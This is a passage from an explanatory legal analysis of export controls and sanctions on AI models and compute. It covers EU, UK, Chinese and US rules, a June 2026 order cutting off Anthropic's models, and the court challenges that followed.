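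EU nationals must obey the ban wherever they live. An Irish engineer at a GPU-rental firm in Dubai could violate it by setting up a cluster for a Russian oil company, even if the firm has no European owners. Unlike OFAC's rules, the EU regulation does not impose liability on someone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it.

National authorities can license some otherwise prohibited services, for example for humanitarian purposes or for Russian companies with European or other allied owners. But the automatic exemption for health emergencies and natural disasters does not cover AI or computing services, so a European provider would need a license to help a Russian hospital analyze scans during an epidemic.

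Authorities can also license AI services and computing power that are "strictly necessary for the contribution of Russian nationals to international open-source projects". The ban doesn't cover individuals, so this provision probably helps Russian nationals who contribute through an employer in Russia.

It is less certain whether a European repository may let Russian companies download open weights. "Access to models" could include a download, but the Commission describes a customer who uses a hosted model without managing it. In its answers on tourism, the Commission says that a ban on travel services does not cover guidebooks for the general public, because EU sanctions respect freedom of information. A repository could make a similar argument about weights that it offers to everyone, though they are less obviously a publication than a guidebook is.

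A separate part of Article 5n bans software for managing companies, for industrial design and manufacture, and for certain banking uses. The ban covers any method of delivery, including the cloud. The European Commission says the older ban on IT consultancy generally doesn't cover other cloud services, so until November 2025 European companies could usually rent GPUs to Russian businesses. To supply the Russian government, providers need prior approval even for services that Article 5n doesn't name.

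Ukrinform's *EU Commission reveals details of 20th sanctions package against Russia* reports that the EU has since adopted a restriction on cybersecurity services to Russia. New packages take time because every member state has to agree. According to Xinhua's *EU agrees on 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026), the Commission proposed that package in June 2026 and ambassadors reached a political agreement on July 23. All 27 governments still had to approve it formally. The EU's sanctions procedure could hardly have produced, in a single evening, an order like the one Anthropic received.

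### British rules

British export law still resembles the EU's, and the EU regulation itself applies in Northern Ireland. Sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically, or giving someone abroad access to it, can require a license. In its guidance on cloud storage, the Export Control Joint Unit, Britain's licensing office, treats the locations of the sender and the intended recipient as decisive, not the server's location. A company in Bristol can therefore keep controlled designs on a properly secured server in Dublin for its British staff, but letting an engineer in Bangalore open them counts as a transfer to India.

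Britain has added its own controls on quantum and chipmaking technology, but it does not appear to list model weights or AI services. The government can require a license for unlisted items by informing an exporter of a military or weapons risk. It can also restrict technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction programs.

British sanctions ban providing IT consultancy and design services to people connected with Russia, including individuals who live there. In April 2025 Britain extended the ban to certain business and industrial design software. The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation can fine a company up to £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater, without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules.

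The table compares typical services to Russian customers who are not on any sanctions list, assuming that no license applies.

| Service | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted translation model for a Moscow company | Probably allowed | Prohibited | Probably allowed |
| GPU rental to a Moscow company | Probably allowed, except to run certain business or design software | Prohibited | Probably allowed |
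| Cloud software for managing that company | Prohibited, unless the exclusion applies | Prohibited | Probably prohibited |
| Chatbot for a private person in Moscow | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

### Chinese rules

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers services as well as goods and technology, whereas BIS has difficulty controlling services because they are not items. The law applies to transfers out of China and to Chinese citizens and organizations that supply controlled items to foreigners. It could cover a foreigner's use of a hosted model if the government put that service on a control list.

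A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. In August 2020 the government added technology for recommending content to individual users and for certain AI interfaces. President Trump was then trying to force the sale of TikTok, and the change gave Beijing a say in whether a sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm.

The catalogue does not appear to name the weights of general-purpose models. The rules behind it cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and posting a file online for free doesn't fit easily into any of these. A paid license to a foreign company, with engineers to help install the model, would be much easier to control.

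No published Chinese rule appears to forbid developers from releasing open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its full weights by July 27. But they think relying on open-weight models carries more political risk than people commonly assume. Beijing could stop the next release by adding weights to the catalogue, although companies that had already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it.

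The Chinese government can also restrict a particular company without adding an entry to its published control list. Under the Export Control Law, it can notify an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because of a risk to national security, and it can impose temporary controls for up to two years. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded by Chinese developers, complied with the export rules. Manus had already moved to Singapore, so relocating does not necessarily end the government's interest in a company's technology.

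### How American law applies abroad

American export controls still apply to US-origin chips and unpublished software in a European data center. The US government can also pressure the company that runs the data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56 percent by value.

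These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power, included planned projects and could not identify an operator for about half of them. They argue that the United States could use American operators to regulate chips that are already abroad. That would work best through the parent company, because a subsidiary formed under German law is not a "US person" under the EAR.

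Two countries' bans seldom conflict. If the EU forbids a service to Russia that American law permits, a company can obey both laws by refusing the customer. A conflict arises when one country orders a company to refuse a customer and another forbids the company to comply with that order.

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies from complying with certain American laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran, unless the Commission authorizes it. It also lets companies recover damages for losses those laws cause. European subsidiaries of American companies have to obey the statute, but their European branches do not. Britain kept a version of the statute after leaving the EU. Neither version lists the American export control rules on AI chips.

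China has two broader measures. Under rules from January 2021, the Commerce Ministry can order companies not to comply with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted that June, forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations. Those who suffer losses can sue in Chinese courts.

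### A Chinese-owned customer in Germany

Suppose the German subsidiary of an American cloud company rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a battery maker in Munich, whose ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen. The battery maker uses them to train a model for designing new materials. The US government orders the cloud company to end the rental.

The order has a fairly clear legal basis if the rental began after the November rule took effect. A thousand H100s exceed the threshold in section 744.24, and BIS treats the new service as a transfer of the chips within Germany, so the subsidiary needs a license even though it is a German company. If the customer rented only 500 H100s, BIS would need another ground, such as military-intelligence use. Sanctions could also be a ground, but under most OFAC programs the prohibition would apply to the American parent and its staff, not directly to the German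 subsidiary.

The EU blocking statute would not protect the customer, since section 744.24 is not on its list. It could if the United States had invoked one of the listed Iran laws. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German telephone company that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. The court held that the statute applied even though no American authority had specifically ordered the company to do so. A company doesn't normally have to give reasons for ending a contract. But if the evidence suggests that it was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason. The court also told national judges to weigh the economic harm the company would suffer if it had to continue the service.

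The subsidiary should still be careful about what it signs, because German foreign trade rules forbid residents to declare, in the course of foreign trade, that they will take part in a boycott of another country. A written promise to its American parent never to serve Chinese-owned companies might be an illegal boycott declaration. A statement that a particular shipment needs an American export license is much safer.

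The battery maker could ask a German court to restore the service, as Nayara Energy did in India. An American order is not German law, so the result would depend mainly on the contract. If the contract let the cloud company stop the service when US law required it, the company would have a good defense. Otherwise it might owe damages, although the court could consider the serious penalties the company would face in the United States for continuing.

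The Shenzhen parent could also sue in China under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The cloud company would probably reply that its customer was German and that an export license requirement isn't a sanction. A Chinese court might not accept those arguments. A provider with revenue or assets in China would have much more to lose than one without.

The cloud company will probably follow the US rules, because it needs American chips and software for all its data centers, whereas in the German case it would lose one customer and perhaps have to pay damages. It might keep the customer if it could separate some of the service from the controlled chips and so reduce the rental to below the threshold.

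### Allied reactions to the June 2026 shutdown

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its release, but British users lost access on June 12 along with everyone else. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, described Europeans as angry and said the order had hurt people who used the models to defend computer systems. She argued that the order showed allied governments that building their operations on American models left them dependent on Washington.

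Woodward and Rogoyski call this dependence a serious national security exposure, but more a future danger than an immediate one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. They doubt that most countries can respond by training their own frontier models. The cost of the most advanced models grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

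They propose that allied governments negotiate guarantees of access. A developer's promise would give allies little assurance by itself, because the developer would have to break it if BIS required a license. A standing license exception for allied governments and operators of power grids or hospitals would be more useful. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for allied companies covered only moving and storing weights. But BIS could withdraw any exception about as quickly as it granted it, so allies would also want a commitment in an international agreement.

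Some companies had offered guarantees before the shutdown. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to put that promise in its contracts with European governments. Customers would benefit from Microsoft's legal resources, but the company would still have to obey the order if it lost, and probably while the case was pending unless a judge suspended the order.

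Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that countries run models on infrastructure they control and use open weights as a hedge. A European hospital that runs published weights on its own servers would not have lost service in June. If it ran them in an American cloud company's data center in Frankfurt instead, the US government could still pressure the operator. Even the hospital's own servers would probably contain chips subject to US export controls, so the hospital might need US permission to replace them.

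## Grounds for challenging an order in court

A company that thinks a federal agency has ignored the evidence or misread the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The act requires agencies to take public comments on most new rules and lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious" or contrary to law.

ECRA exempts BIS from nearly all of this. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review do not apply to BIS's work under the export control part of ECRA. BIS could therefore put the November rule into force before taking comments, and a court cannot strike down a letter like the June order just because Commerce explained it poorly. The main exception is for civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing.

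IEEPA has no such exemption from APA review, and the Tornado Cash users relied on the APA when they beat OFAC in *Van Loon*. A provider therefore has a much better chance of getting a court to examine the reasons for an instruction if it comes from OFAC instead of BIS.

### What ECRA leaves open

A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its statutory powers (an ultra vires claim). In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed such a claim despite a similar exemption in an earlier export law. It ruled for the exporter because a Commerce official had overturned a hearing judge's decision in a way the statute did not permit.

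Few ultra vires claims succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last-minute throw in American football. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not let BIS put it on the Entity List over forced labor. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. It required the company to show that BIS had violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory", not just that BIS had probably misread the statute.

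This standard weakens what critics consider their best argument against the June order, that letting someone use a hosted model releases nothing. A judge might agree with the critics and still find that BIS's reading is not wrong enough to justify blocking the order. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision ending deference to agencies' legal interpretations may not help the critics, because the Court based it on a section of the APA that ECRA makes inapplicable.

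Commerce cited two grounds, and one of them, section 4817, requires notice and comment. That requirement is a more promising basis for a claim because it is specific and mandatory. But a plaintiff would also have to defeat the other ground, military intelligence, which has no such requirement.

Courts sometimes enforce limits on who may act. Law360's *3NOD Digital (Hong Kong) Limited v. United States Department of State* (2025) reports a March 2026 ruling that a State Department office had no authority to deny a Hong Kong electronics company's request to leave a sanctions list. The judge sent the request back for review. This argument would have been weak against the June letter because the Commerce Secretary signed it himself.

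Courts can also hear constitutional claims. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must say so clearly if it intends to bar such claims, and ECRA does not mention them.

In either kind of case, judges tend to accept the government's predictions about national security. The government can also show a judge classified evidence that the plaintiff never sees. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic while it considered the company's challenge. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described Anthropic's potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

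### Legion's lawsuit

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, eleven days after the shutdown. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of the company's developers are Canadians who work from Canada.

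MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists three claims, none of them constitutional:

- **ECRA.** Legion argued that the order went beyond the statute. This was an ultra vires claim, and probably its best one.
- **IEEPA.** Commerce did not rely on IEEPA, but Legion invoked its exemption for informational materials, which also limits section 4817.
- **The APA.** This claim faced the exemption in section 4821. Legion could have replied that an order outside ECRA is not an exercise of power under ECRA, but if courts accepted that, the exemption would mean very little.

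Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order while the case continued. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company can't regain the ground it loses to competitors during a suspension.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was one of the defendants when an Anthropic customer sued the US government over losing access to AI models, according to 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Naming him was sensible because, under a doctrine older than the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court can order an individual official to stop exceeding his powers even when the United States hasn't consented to be sued. The government's general consent to suits like this one is in the part of the APA that the Export Control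 Reform Act (ECRA) excludes.

Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the license requirement and Legion regained access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that one of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no judge ruled on.

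### Whether a customer can sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing. It must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy.

Legion was clearly injured, but Commerce had addressed its order to Anthropic. The government could have argued that Anthropic caused the injury by shutting off Americans the order didn't cover. That argument would probably have failed, because the Supreme Court lets plaintiffs sue over harm that comes through a third party's predictable response to a government action. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's emission rules for carmakers, because selling more electric cars would predictably reduce fuel sales. Anthropic's shutdown was also predictable, because it had no quick way to check users' nationality. The order also directly prevented Anthropic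 from serving Legion's developers in Canada without a license.

A customer of a hosted model rarely has trouble showing that overturning an order would probably restore access. A court usually can't make a developer serve anyone, but Anthropic plainly wanted its customers back, and it restored Fable 5 the day after Commerce withdrew the requirement.

### Whether withdrawing an order ends the case

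A federal court normally dismisses a case as moot once there is nothing left for it to remedy, so the government can try to avoid a ruling by withdrawing the challenged order first. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, describes one attempt. A group that publishes files for 3D-printed guns asked for an injunction in May 2021. Before the court ruled, the government argued that the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated exports of the files.

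A case can continue after the defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct if the defendant might start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case wasn't moot, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't do the same thing again. Lutnick gave even less assurance in his letter of June 30, which expressly reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. Legion therefore had a good argument for continuing its case, but little commercial reason to pay for the litigation.

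Another exception covers disputes that are likely to recur but always end too soon for a court to decide. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short for full review, and the June requirement lasted 18 days. Legion would still have had to show a reasonable expectation that the government would again restrict a model Legion used.

### The First Amendment argument

Neither exception would have helped much if Legion had no strong claim to continue with. A future plaintiff would probably add a First Amendment claim, which section 4821 does not affect. The argument has three steps:

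1. Computer code can be speech, and so can model weights.
2. Americans have a right to receive that speech, even from abroad.
3. Requiring a license before someone may speak is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

The government's 1990s controls on encryption software produced the best precedents for this argument, but they are weaker than people often suppose.

| Case | What the government restricted | Decision | Force today |
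|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Posting encryption source code that a graduate student had written | Source code was speech, and the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint | None as precedent. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. |
| *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | A law professor's posting of encryption code | The First Amendment protects source code. The court did not decide whether the license requirement was valid. | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
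| *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (Fifth Circuit, 2016) | Posting files for 3D-printed guns | No preliminary injunction, because of the national security interest. The court did not decide the speech claim. | Binding in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but only on when to grant an injunction |
| *TikTok v. Garland* (Supreme Court, 2025) | Distributing and hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it | The law was valid, even assuming that the First Amendment applied | Binding everywhere, though the Court called its analysis narrow |

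*Junger* is the only one of these cases that a plaintiff can cite as binding on the first step. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people can't read. Nobody reads model weights that way, although researchers do study them to learn how a model works. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* limited its reasoning to source code, and weights are more like object code. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful here, since the Second Circuit held that object code can be speech too, but it allowed the government to restrict that code because of what it does when a computer runs it.

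Older support for the second step comes from *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The sender's rights didn't matter, because the addressees had their own right to receive the material. This matters for an AI order because foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Court confirmed in 2020. Legion could therefore have brought a First Amendment claim that its Canadian developers could not have brought from Canada. TikTok's users also claimed a right to receive information, but the Court only assumed that the law burdened their rights.

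The third step depended on *Bernstein*, in which a Ninth Circuit panel objected that officials could refuse a license almost at will, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge. The same objections apply to a letter like the one in June, because BIS presumes it will deny applications and ECRA exempts the letter from ordinary judicial review. In *Defense Distributed*, one Fifth Circuit judge agreed, in dissent, that the license requirement was a prior restraint.

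The government would respond by citing *TikTok*, where the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a moderately strict test for laws that restrict speech without targeting its content. A restriction passes if it serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Commerce could argue that it restricts who gets a powerful tool, regardless of what they use it to say. But the Court in *TikTok* was deferring to Congress, which had passed a law after years of investigation. A judge may defer less to a letter from a single official.

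### Publishing weights and serving answers

The First Amendment argument is strongest for a developer that wants to publish weights but would need a license. This is close to *Bernstein* and *Junger*, since the license would determine what an American may post publicly online. BIS now avoids the problem by excluding published material from the EAR. If it removed that exclusion for weights, the developer could concede that weights do dangerous things as well as convey information, but argue that the restriction achieves little. A court would probably see little benefit in restricting an American developer if anyone could download a comparable Chinese model.

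A hosted model's answers are easier to recognize as speech because they are mostly ordinary text, but it is less clear whose speech they are. The model has no constitutional rights, and the developer doesn't know what the model will write. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, which supports the second step of the argument.

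The government could not fully answer a First Amendment challenge by saying that in June it restricted only answers to foreigners. Foreign persons living in the United States also have First Amendment rights, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988) that the amendment protects Americans' speech to foreign audiences.

The breadth of the June order would have helped both sides. The government could call the order content-neutral because it covered answers on every subject. But the government was worried about cyberattacks, and the order also burdened a great deal of other speech, such as a French student's questions about Molière, for no obvious reason. An order limited to the model's help with exploiting software flaws would be easier to defend as necessary but harder to defend as content-neutral, because BIS would be choosing which subjects a model may discuss with foreigners.

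The government has a strong precedent for restricting help to named enemies. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even about peaceful activities. BIS could probably forbid a developer to answer any question from Russia's military-intelligence agency, whatever the subject.

### Vagueness and lack of notice

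The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people under rules too vague to follow. The June letter defined "foreign person" clearly enough, but it was less clear whether answering such a person's prompt was an "export". The November rule leaves similar doubt about whether to combine different customers' computing power.

The argument that a rule is unclear is more useful against a penalty than against the order itself. A company can ask BIS what an order means before acting, so a judge has little reason to block the order for vagueness. But if BIS fined a provider for remote use that took place before BIS sent any letter, the provider could point to the three advisory opinions in which BIS had said that such use was not an export. The D.C. Circuit held in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995) that an agency can't penalize a company for breaking a rule the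 company could not reasonably have understood.

Due process may also entitle a company to a hearing before the government takes its property. The closest case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). A Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the President ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. As far as is known, Anthropic received no comparable opportunity before the June letter. The government would reply that nobody has a vested right to export, and that in an emergency it can act first and hear objections later.

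Legion would have had more difficulty. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, but due process usually protects only those whom the government acts against directly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped funding a nursing home, and its residents had to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing, because the government had taken nothing from them directly.

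### Retaliation

The First Amendment also bars the government from punishing a company for criticizing it. Anthropic has won one case on this ground, though over a different measure from the June order. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models. The company refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued its position in public. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

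Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the test she applied, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then escape liability only by proving that it would have responded the same way anyway.

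The government's words were the main evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and in the memo justifying the designation, the government complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Other evidence suggested that officials did not fear sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after he formally signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to the company about their contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

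Anthropic also won its due process and APA claims but lost its ultra vires claim against the President's directive. If Congress had exempted the Pentagon's decision from the APA, as it has exempted BIS's decisions, Anthropic could have won only on its constitutional claims.

The government had already appealed the preliminary injunction that Lin granted in March, and the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling too, but it is unclear whether the government has appealed.

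Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic lost there 2–1 on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude created a national security risk, and it rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the statute, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

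On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the September decision matters more than the California one to anyone who sues over an export order in Washington, as Legion did.

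A retaliation claim against the June order would have been harder to prove. The government appeared to single Anthropic out, but Lutnick's letter did not attack the company as Hegseth had, and the government could cite the bypass of Fable's safeguards as a separate reason. Anthropic never sued over the order. Legion could hardly have sued for retaliation, because the speech at issue was Anthropic's.

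### The Xiaomi and Luokung rulings

Two Chinese companies won preliminary injunctions against the Pentagon in 2021 without any constitutional ruling in their favor. The Pentagon had listed the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung as "Communist Chinese military companies", which would have barred Americans from buying their shares. Judge Rudolph Contreras, in Washington, granted Xiaomi's injunction in March and Luokung's in May.

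The Pentagon's case against Xiaomi relied heavily on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award that the Chinese government had given its founder. Judge Contreras found that this was probably not enough evidence and that the Pentagon had misapplied the legal definition. He also doubted that the case involved weighty national security interests. The Pentagon soon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

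These were APA arguments, so Anthropic and Legion could not have used them against the June order. A provider could still use them against OFAC, but would probably find it harder to win because judges have been more deferential since. In September 2025 another judge of the same court upheld the Pentagon's decision to put the drone maker DJI on a similar list, although he rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons.

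### What a court could order, and how quickly

In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or hours. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once. A preliminary injunction lasts until the end of the case. To get one, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm that money could not repair later, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it. Courts give national security heavy weight when they consider hardships and the public interest, as in *Defense Distributed*.

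A customer that wins in court might recover only its own access. Under the APA, a court can vacate an agency's decision for everyone. Without the APA, a judge has to rely on an injunction, and the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that an injunction should generally go no further than the plaintiff needs. If Legion had won, the judge might have barred Commerce from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion but left every other customer cut off. Anthropic could have obtained much more by suing, because an injunction protecting it would have let it serve everyone.

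A court that blocks an order still leaves the government other lawful options. When Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, she did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products. If a judge blocked an export order for lack of notice, BIS could give notice and issue it again. The plaintiff is unlikely to be compensated for losses the blocked order caused, because the United States has not generally agreed to pay damages for such orders.

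Courts have ruled on emergency requests at quite different speeds:

| Case | Filed | First ruling on emergency relief | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's challenge to the app store ban (2020) | September 18 | Granted September 27 | 9 |
| Anthropic's California case (2026) | March 9 | Granted March 26 | 17 |
| Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case (2026) | March 9 | Denied April 8 | 30 |
| Xiaomi's case (2021) | January 29 | Granted March 12 | 42 |

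Final decisions take much longer. Anthropic waited 171 days for one in California and 200 days in the D.C. Circuit. Legion sued seven days before Commerce withdrew the June requirement, less time than any of these courts took to issue even a preliminary ruling.
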